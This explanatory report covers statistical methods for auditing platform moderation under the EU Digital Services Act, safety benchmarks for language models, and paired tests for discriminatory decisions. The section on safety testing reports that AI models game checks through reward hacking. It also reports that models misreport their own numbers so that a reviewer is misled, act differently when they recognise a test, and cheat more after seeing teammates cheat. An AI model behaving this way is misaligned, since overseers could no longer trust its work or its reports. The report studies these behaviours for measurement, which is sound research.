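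TikTok told users why it had recommended a video. Researchers set up test accounts that never commented on anything, and for 34 per cent of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would instead conclude that users' comments shaped their feeds. Solarova and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason not to judge a platform by information it supplies about itself. The results show that the explanation was false for these accounts, but not how often it is false for real users, many of whom do comment. The experiment would also be hard to repeat, because TikTok has since removed some of the features involved.

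### How many posts an auditor has to check

The auditor must first choose which posts to sample. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, distinguish between sampling posts before publication and sampling them after moderation. Suppose users upload 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules, and the platform removes 90 of the 100. Violations make up 1 per cent of uploads but about 0.1 per cent of what stays online. A platform that removes nothing would have the same rate online if only about 0.1 per cent of its uploads broke the rules. An outsider can usually sample only what stays online, and so can't tell whether a low rate is due to good moderation or to users uploading few violations.

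In a simple random sample every post has the same chance of selection, so the share of violations in the sample is an unbiased estimate of prevalence. But detecting rare violations takes a large sample. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 posts and finds no violations. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore rule out a prevalence above roughly 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not a lower one. On a platform with 10 million new posts a day, a prevalence of 0.3 per cent would mean 30,000 violating posts. If the true prevalence were 0.1 per cent, about 37 in 100 such samples would contain no violations.

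Comparing two platforms takes far more posts. The usual formula for the number needed from each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. Power is the chance that the audit will detect a difference of this size if it exists. To tell a prevalence of 0.10 per cent from one of 0.15 per cent, the auditor needs about 78,000 posts per platform. Those samples would contain around 78 violating posts from one platform and 117 from the other. At 30 seconds a post, reviewing them would take about 650 hours per platform. Making the same comparison separately in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take almost 1.9 million posts per platform.

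A large sample doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly mark one acceptable post in 1,000 as a violation, a true prevalence of 0.10 per cent will look like 0.20 per cent. The auditor can save work by sampling more heavily from posts that software flags, then weighting the results to match the whole platform. But violations the software misses will still be as rare in the rest of the sample.

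### The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit at least once a year. The platforms choose and pay these contracted auditors, but the law sets conditions for the auditors' independence.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion doesn't show how many duties the platform failed. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable confidence must explain why. The auditor must also justify the size of any sample, but the rules set no minimum.

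The auditor has limited freedom to choose the yardstick. Before the audit, the platform provides the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor must base the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor finds questionable, the conclusion is "positive with comments". Deloitte, which carries out such audits, notes that the Commission removed from its draft any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. Many platforms and audit firms had asked for this change.

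Some of these benchmarks are now public. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook interprets "timely" handling of users' complaints to mean within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook interprets "frequently" as seven violations in a year. Another platform could choose three, and both could get a positive conclusion for following their own rule. In the accounting firm EY's audit of YouTube, Google's responsibilities include "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks".

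Auditors also disagree about when to give a conclusion. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold one in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the platform over the same duty. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that four of the first 19 services, including Facebook and TikTok, received no conclusion on their main risk management duties because of such investigations.

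X was under investigation too, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on some of these duties. FTI found, for example, that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system contributed to risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The main change between the two audits was the auditor, so the lack of negative conclusions on these duties in the second audit doesn't show that X had resolved the problems.

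In the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. An auditor can evidently reach a negative conclusion under the existing rules. FTI may be stricter than its competitors, or its clients may comply less well, but we can't tell which from these cases.

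### Four reports on the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024, to see how auditors test a platform's algorithms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. All four reports cover the same three duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed selects content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence on whether changing the settings worked throughout the period |
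| Show minors no advertising that relies on profiling | Said it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted users' stated ages; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors because of an investigation |
| Don't target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted criteria | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

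Audits by the same firm also differed, as EY tested YouTube's settings more thoroughly than Facebook's. The law requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. EY checked whether Facebook users could choose this feed, but not whether their choice lasted, so its check could miss a setting that works badly. Holznagel notes that campaign groups had criticised Facebook and Instagram because users' choice of this feed didn't last, a problem EY didn't mention.

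Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones without published figures to support them. Ranking the platforms by their results is therefore risky. A negative conclusion is supposed to mean that the auditor is reasonably confident the platform broke the rule, and missing evidence doesn't establish that. The comparison covers only three duties and draws only on the public versions of the reports. EY may have given its accuracy figures in a confidential annex.

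### Two counts of the same decisions

Platforms have to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to the EU's public Transparency Database. Twice a year, they also have to publish transparency reports with moderation totals. Auditors must check that such public information contains no material errors.

The totals have been hard to interpret from the start. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) added up the categories in Instagram's first report and got 4.9 million removals, but the stated total was 76.3 million. The missing 71.4 million may be mostly spam, which had no category of its own in that report but was by far the largest category in the next one.

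In July 2025 the EU introduced a standard template for the reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first reports to use it with the 630 million statements that eight platforms had sent to the database for the same six months. All eight were inconsistent in some way. The table shows how many decisions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms and conditions. This number should be the same in the reports and the database.

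| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
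| X | None | 20.87 million |

Facebook made about 1,100 times as many of these decisions as YouTube according to the database, but about six times as many according to the reports.

Either the database or a platform's own report can have the lower count. Snapchat had about 1.76 million decisions that followed a notice of illegal content in the database, but only 2,961 in its report. It may have categorized some decisions differently in the two sources, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the 2.45 million statements of any kind it sent to the database equal only about an eighth of the own-initiative decisions in its report.

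The platforms' reports and the database also differ on how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled almost all its decisions in the database as made without automation, yet reported making them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

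The cause could be mistakes, different ways of counting or different readings of the rules. Readers can't tell which from the published data, nor can they tell which channel is more accurate or identify decisions that a platform left out of both. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission discussed the inconsistencies with platforms, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, and the participants promised to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible. Until the figures improve, anyone comparing platforms should use the same channel for all of them and check whether the other channel gives the same ranking.

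### Checking controls or testing behaviour

Most DSA auditors focus on controls, the procedures a platform uses to make sure it complies. They read documents, interview staff, inspect samples of code and repeat some procedures, much as they would in a financial audit. One argument for this approach is its breadth, since the DSA covers complaints procedures, record-keeping and staffing as well as algorithms. Auditors can't use a test account to find out whether a platform keeps the documents behind its risk assessments. Solarova and colleagues accept this argument and want behavioural tests to supplement such audits, not replace them.

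Auditors can also point to the European Commission's rules, under which they assess a platform's controls first and choose tests according to how strong those controls are. The rules require tests of an algorithm only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers the tests necessary. The law's terms are also new and vague, and EY's contract with Meta excludes legal interpretation. Auditors who withhold conclusions during an investigation argue that the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. X similarly justified not acting on FTI's findings by saying that the Commission might interpret the duties differently.

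Holznagel argues that the Digital Services Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, and that an auditor who adopts the platform's interpretation assesses only whether the platform follows its own reading of it. He sees no legal basis for auditors to skip duties that are under investigation. Tests are compulsory when an auditor has doubts, and he thinks an investigation is a good reason to have them. He also points out that EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms because algorithms may not work as intended, which he considers a reason to test them.

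Solarova and colleagues add that a financial control that works today will normally work tomorrow, but a recommendation system keeps learning from new data. A one-day inspection is therefore weak evidence about a whole year. This objection is strong for duties that concern what a feed does, such as giving users a real choice, but much weaker for duties such as keeping records.

Solarova and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. The auditor would create test accounts for ages 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same interests, run each account for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days, and count the advertisements that matched those interests. If the minors' accounts didn't receive significantly fewer of these than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

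This rule could wrongly fail or pass a platform. With only a few accounts, a real difference might not be statistically significant, and the auditor could accuse a platform that had done nothing wrong. A platform that profiled minors less than adults could pass, although the law bans platforms from showing profiling-based advertising to users they know are minors. Comparing minors with each other would be better. If accounts used to watch beauty videos get more beauty advertisements than otherwise identical accounts used to watch gaming videos, the platform is probably using their behaviour to choose the advertisements. The auditor would still have to rule out advertisements that merely match the video on the screen, and decide in advance how large a difference the test must be able to detect.

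## Testing language models for unsafe output

Someone testing a language model can write prompts that are likely to provoke violations, whereas auditors of content moderation have to search for rare ones. A safety test suite is a set of such prompts and a procedure for scoring the model's answers. Because the tester picks difficult prompts, the score doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers. Scores can be used to compare models if the testers used the same suite and sampled, judged and counted the answers in the same way.

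### From prompts to a score

Most suites follow the same steps:

1. The tester sends the model a fixed list of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime.
2. The tester repeats each prompt, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time.
3. A judge labels each answer harmful or acceptable. The judge can be a person, but is often another language model with written instructions.
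4. A scoring rule combines the labels for each prompt.
5. An aggregate combines the results for all prompts into one number or grade.

Suppose a tester runs each of 200 prompts five times, and 60 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. The harmful answers come from 36 prompts: 18 produced one each, 16 produced two each, and two produced five each.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
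| Count every attempt | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| A prompt fails if any attempt is harmful | 36 / 200 | 18% |
| A prompt fails if most attempts are harmful | 2 / 200 | 1% |

The rate per attempt is suited to questions about a single request, and the rate per prompt to questions about someone who keeps asking. The rate per prompt also depends on how many attempts the tester makes on each prompt, so a report that gives this rate has to state that number. With these data, the rate per prompt would have averaged 6 per cent if the tester had stopped after one attempt, and 10 per cent after two.

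The same contrast appears in real results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results from the security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to get models to break their rules. Of the 5.7 million attempts, 2.8 per cent succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 per cent, succeeded at least once.

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so repeating prompts adds less evidence than the same number of independent answers would. If the 1,000 answers in the example were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 6 per cent rate would run from 4.5 to 7.5 per cent. Treating the 200 prompts as the sample gives a wider interval, from 3.9 to 8.1 per cent. More attempts at the same prompts would narrow this interval only slightly, so the tester needs more prompts to get a much more precise estimate.

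### How three tools reach a result

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, grades models with a suite called AILuminate. Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard, and MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret so that developers can't train models on them. To be graded "Excellent", a model must give fewer than one violating answer in 1,000. All the other grades depend on how the model's share of violating answers compares with that of a reference system. A model is "Very Good" if its share is less than half the reference's, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference's, "Fair" if it is up to three times as high, and "Poor" above that.

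A model that fails 6 per cent of the time would be graded "Good" if the reference system failed 5 per cent of the time, but "Fair" if the reference system failed 3 per cent of the time. Two AILuminate grades are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same prompts and the same reference system.

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, averages a model's scores on five existing tests. Two language models score most of the answers, and HELM averages the two scores. One test includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model loses points for refusing them, and another measures bias. The overall average can hide a weakness, since a model that scores 0.99 on four tests and 0.69 on the fifth averages 0.93, the same as a model that scores 0.93 on all five.

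Inspect, a toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute for building and running tests, lets the user choose the yardstick. By default it averages repeated attempts, which gives the 6 per cent in the example. The user can instead keep the highest value for each prompt, which gives 18 per cent if harmful answers are coded as 1 and safe ones as 0. If the user has coded them the other way round, one safe answer is enough for a prompt to count as safe. Only the two prompts with five harmful answers then fail, which gives 1 per cent. Readers therefore can't tell how a tester calculated a score just from knowing that the tester used Inspect.

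### One name, several measures

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Only seven are in its "Popular" tier, for benchmarks that are widely cited or have become community standards. 165 are in English only, so they provide little evidence about how a chatbot answers in Polish or Hindi, and 137 have stale code repositories. A stale benchmark may still run, but its prompts have had longer to enter training data, and the model it used as a judge may no longer be available.

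Many of these benchmarks use the same names for different measures:

| Name | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of prompts labelled correctly as harmful or safe (GuardEval); share of short factual questions answered correctly (SimpleQA); share of cases in which the model followed explicit rules (RuLES) |
| Safety score | Whether the model withholds forbidden information (NESSiE); an equally weighted score for safety towards individual students (CASTLE); a weighted score for medical safety (MedSafetyBench) |
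| Refusal rate | How often the model refuses harmful requests (SafetyPrompts); how often it refuses safe ones (OR-Bench); how often it rightly declines to answer when uncertain (T3) |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that succeed; number of different strategies that succeed; a score that also reflects how severe the harm is |

A model that refused everything would have a refusal rate of 100 per cent on both benchmarks, which is the best possible result on SafetyPrompts and the worst on OR-Bench. The attack success rates are harder to tell apart because a lower figure is better on all of them. If 60 of 1,000 attempts succeed and all 60 use the same one of ten strategies, the rate is 6 per cent counted by attempts and 10 per cent counted by strategies.

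Solanke also found the reverse problem, where one benchmark uses different names for several measures that come from almost the same procedure. Good scores on three such measures may amount to one piece of evidence. The catalogue doesn't list how often either problem occurs, so the examples don't show what share of published comparisons is wrong.

### How judges and refusals reorder models

Two testers can look at the same answers and disagree about which model is safer. Suppose models A and B each answer 200 harmful prompts once. A gives 10 fully harmful answers and 2 partly harmful ones, such as a refusal followed by some useful detail. B gives 4 fully harmful answers and 16 partly harmful ones. Both models also receive 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and A refuses 10 of them while B refuses 50.

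| What counts as a failure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully harmful answers | 10 / 200 = 5% | 4 / 200 = 2% | B |
| Fully or partly harmful answers | 12 / 200 = 6% | 20 / 200 = 10% | A |
| Fully harmful answers and needless refusals | 20 / 400 = 5% | 54 / 400 = 13.5% | A |

Model B does better than model A if the judge overlooks partial answers and refusals aren't counted. Changing either rule puts A ahead. A company choosing a model for a medical helpline might care about needless refusals as much as harmful answers, since patients need answers to questions about overdoses.

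NESSiE deals with refusals by pairing prompts. In each pair, the model has to withhold information from someone who isn't allowed to have it and provide information to someone who is, and the joint score counts only pairs in which it does both. A model that always refuses withholds information correctly in every pair but has a joint score of zero. If a model succeeds at each half in 90 of 100 pairs, its joint score could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent, so the joint score has to be measured directly.

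A judge's mistakes can also make models look more alike. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable ones. For a model whose true failure rate is 6 per cent, the measured rate will be 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.02, or 6.7 per cent. For a model with a true rate of 1 per cent, it will be 2.8 per cent. The first model fails six times as often as the second, but its measured rate is only 2.4 times as high. Most of the second model's apparent failures are false alarms.

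Researchers usually check the judge by comparing it with people. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to satisfy an automated check without doing the work properly. They compared a language model judge, hidden tests of the code and a detector for edited test files with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. This is only partly reassuring, because judges are most likely to differ on ambiguous cases. AISI tested its own automated cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

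Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The runs looked like false alarms, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code and that its explanation had misled the reviewer.

The scoring rule can affect results as much as the judge does. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited frontier models' runs on a cybersecurity benchmark. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate by more than a third, from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. The size of the drop varied widely between models, so counting only honest solutions may change their ranking.

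### When the model recognises the test

A test result is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs.

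The 96 per cent figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic. Its investigators looked at signals inside Mythos 5.2 and linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The two figures don't conflict, because they come from different tests and count different things. But neither measures the size or direction of the effect. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real.

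An auditor can partly measure how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same test with and without a hint that it is one. peralice added a line to a prompt telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line therefore raised the ratio of the older model's cheating rate to the newer one's from 1.7 to 7.6. The post describes a few days' tentative work, and these figures come from a single scenario chosen because it seemed especially telling, so the size of the effect may be untypical. The 34 per cent figure may also underestimate cheating in real use, since the model could have suspected a test even without the hint.

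Suppose a model misbehaves in 7 per cent of the runs it recognises as tests and 34 per cent of other runs. If it recognises 96 per cent of the runs, the measured rate is 0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34, or about 8 per cent. In real use, it would misbehave about four times as often as measured, provided it didn't mistake the situation for a test. The auditor couldn't rely on the unrecognised runs alone, because a test of 1,000 runs would include only 40 of them.

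Identifying those runs is also difficult. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes researchers finding such cases by examining a model's internals. An auditor with black-box access would miss them. According to the same post, the evaluation group Apollo Research found so much test recognition in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A good score may therefore show only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test. Models may also recognise tests for bias.

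### Twenty models on the same scenarios

Gray Swan launched its tracker in early December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was using. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios. It has tested 20 models, including these six:

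| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model was tested on the same scenarios with the same measure, so the results can be compared. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. A model's developer is a poor predictor of how much it cheats, since Google made both the worst model in the table and one of the better ones.

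Small differences are less certain. Faisal reports that the testers ran each scenario variant five times, and gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 per cent is only just outside that range and has its own margin of error, so the ranking of these two models is doubtful. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would be more informative than comparing their averages, because it accounts for some scenarios being more likely than others to elicit unsafe output.

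The average also doesn't show which scenarios the agent cheated in. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, as would an agent that cheated in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. A buyer could avoid the first agent's cheating by keeping it away from that kind of task, but this wouldn't work for the second. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check where an agent cheated.

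The ranking doesn't hold for other hazards. On a benchmark of indirect prompt injection (attacks through hidden instructions), Google's newest models were among the strongest. The ranking doesn't necessarily hold for other tests of cheating either. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on the one that peralice helped build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent among 13 earlier models. Its lower maximum doesn't show that models have become less honest since then, because the models and tasks both differed. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking Like Behavior in LLMs* found, in four scenarios with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, that even small changes of wording can affect results.

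The rates also don't predict how agents will behave in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents could see a still-empty record of their teammates' work, 33 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Some of these agents rarely cheated when working alone, so a low cheating rate in solo tests could give false confidence about a team.

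Like MLCommons, Gray Swan keeps its test items private. This protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario was fair or easy to recognise as a test. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

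## Testing language models for discriminatory decisions

Unlike many harmful answers, a discriminatory one usually can't be recognised on its own. If a language model rates a job application 3 out of 5, nobody can tell from the rating whether the applicant's name affected it. Auditors therefore use paired tests, in which they change only a signal of group membership and compare the answers. Recent paired tests have found gaps in favour of minority applicants, gaps against them and no clear gaps. The models differ, but how researchers set up a test can also change which group the same model appears to favour.

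### Choices in a paired test

| Choice | Options | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A name, pronouns, dialect, or a statement such as "a Black woman" | A model may miss a weak signal, and a richer one changes more than the group |
| Question | Rate, accept or reject one application; rank several; suggest a salary | A model may favour a group in one kind of answer but not in another |
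| Wording | A bare instruction, or one that describes the employer and its standards | Added detail can bring out a gap |
| Base profiles | The applications before the auditor adds the signal | If a profile settles the answer, the signal can't change it |
| Presentation | Transparent or disguised | A model may treat an obvious comparison differently |

A detail in the base profile can determine a model's answer. In a pilot study for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked four models to judge how much pain a patient was in, but the case notes included the patient's own rating. Two models repeated that rating every time, whatever the patient's race or sex. The researchers removed the rating before the main tests.

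In a transparent ranking test, the model sees several applications that are identical except for the names. In a disguised test, the applications differ in content too, and the auditor rotates the names between them. Four prompts are enough for a full rotation of four groups and four applications:

| Prompt | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, application 1 | Black, application 2 | Hispanic, application 3 | Asian, application 4 |
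| 2 | Black, application 3 | White, application 4 | Asian, application 1 | Hispanic, application 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, application 4 | Asian, application 3 | White, application 2 | Black, application 1 |
| 4 | Asian, application 2 | Hispanic, application 1 | Black, application 4 | White, application 3 |

Across the four prompts, each group is assigned each application once and each position once, so differences in quality and position cancel out when the auditor averages the ranks, even though no single prompt contains a matched pair.

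### Gaps in both directions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements. One applicant in each pair had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Pairs where both applicants got the same answer don't affect the gap in acceptance rates, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

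None of the 13 newer models clearly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

The study describes this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model. Most of the gaps are also small by the usual yardstick for hiring, which flags impact ratios below 0.8. If the published acceptance rates are averages of the two groups, the lowest impact ratio for race is about 0.93. For gender, one ratio falls just below 0.8, because Claude 3 Haiku accepted so few applicants that its 5.8-point gap gives men a ratio of about 0.79.

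*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that the direction of the disparity changed within the same set of models. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and varied the names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5 and also ranked several side by side. The table compares each group with White claimants, and a minus sign means a disadvantage.

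| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044, which could be chance |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and it is small. A penalty of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in every 15 rankings.

Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 between the claimants. In transparent tests of race, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount. In disguised tests, the typical model did so in 2 per cent of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The cause of the hardship mattered far more than race, with claimants whose problems had an outside cause receiving $469 more than those who had made a poor choice.

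### An attempt to reproduce the reversal

If ranking generally reverses the result of rating, an auditor could get either verdict on a hiring tool by choosing whether to have it rate or rank candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each field from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public test of AI agents, and combined each with the 40 names that Lukk had used. Five current models rated the profiles, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four. Including the additional checks, this took 40,726 requests.

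The main test, fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black-named and White-named job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. It did not reverse, and the gap differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.15 to 0.17, is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

They also planned 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men). None survived correction for multiple testing, though this doesn't mean that every gap was zero. In lending, Black-named applicants were rated 0.045 points higher than White-named ones, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value of roughly 0.003 would count as significant for a single test, but a lone result among 36 needs a p-value of about 0.0014 or less.

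A null result is more informative if it rules out an effect of a stated size. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published figures as the limits, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

| Format and field | Result for Black names compared with White | Excludes an effect of the published size? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | Yes |
| Rating, lending | +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | Yes |
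| Rating, triage | +0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | Could reliably detect only gaps of 0.132 positions or more | No |
| Ranking, triage | Could reliably detect only gaps of 0.232 positions or more | No |

The first row is consistent even though 0.092 is above 0.090, because the usual test for excluding an effect uses the narrower 90 per cent interval, which ends at 0.084. The rating results also conflict less with Lukk's than the verdicts suggest. His interval for Black claimants runs from 0.05 to 0.14 points, so both studies are compatible with an advantage of about 0.07 points.

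The ranking result for hiring rules out less than it seems to. The researchers disclose that they added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing the first result, because the first sample was too small. The tight interval is for Black applicants, but Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. The paper gives no equally tight interval for Asian applicants.

Two further checks did not settle the question. The researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19, but its estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, about the size of the disputed effects, were indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also reran Lukk's appeals on their five models. Both gaps were in the same direction as in his study, but both intervals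 included zero.

The ranking rules also differed. Lukk asked for a strict order and treated ties as invalid answers, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Lukk found that counting the ties hardly changed his result, but the models might have given more ties if they had known ties were allowed, so forcing a choice may explain part of the reversal.

### Position and a misleading comparison

The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups in the same rankings. According to the paper's abstract, "audit verdicts reflect audit construction more than demographic bias". The position result doesn't support "more", because the interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −0.167 to 0.057. The position effect is comparable to the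 largest group effect but not reliably larger.

Position didn't distort the comparisons between groups here, because the names rotated through every position. In an audit that always listed the White-named candidate first, position could create a gap larger than the penalty Lukk found. Labels can also affect the results. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a small model's apparent bias toward the first résumé in a list was largely a bias toward the label "A", which the first résumé always had.

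A scheduling mistake made rewording the question seem to have a much larger effect than it did. With one new version of the rating instruction, Black-named applicants averaged 3.01 and White-named applicants 3.43, but the mistake had paired Black names with weaker applications. Those same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 with the original wording, so the new wording had changed almost nothing. When the researchers distributed the names evenly, the gap disappeared. Anyone who tests only part of a balanced set should check that the groups still have equally good applications.

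### Ties and the recognition of bias tests

Language models recognise many safety tests, as well as transparent bias tests. Lukk suspects this explains the equal payments, since the models rarely paid equally when appeals differed in the cause of hardship instead of the name. However, unlike a name, the cause of hardship is relevant to who should get aid.

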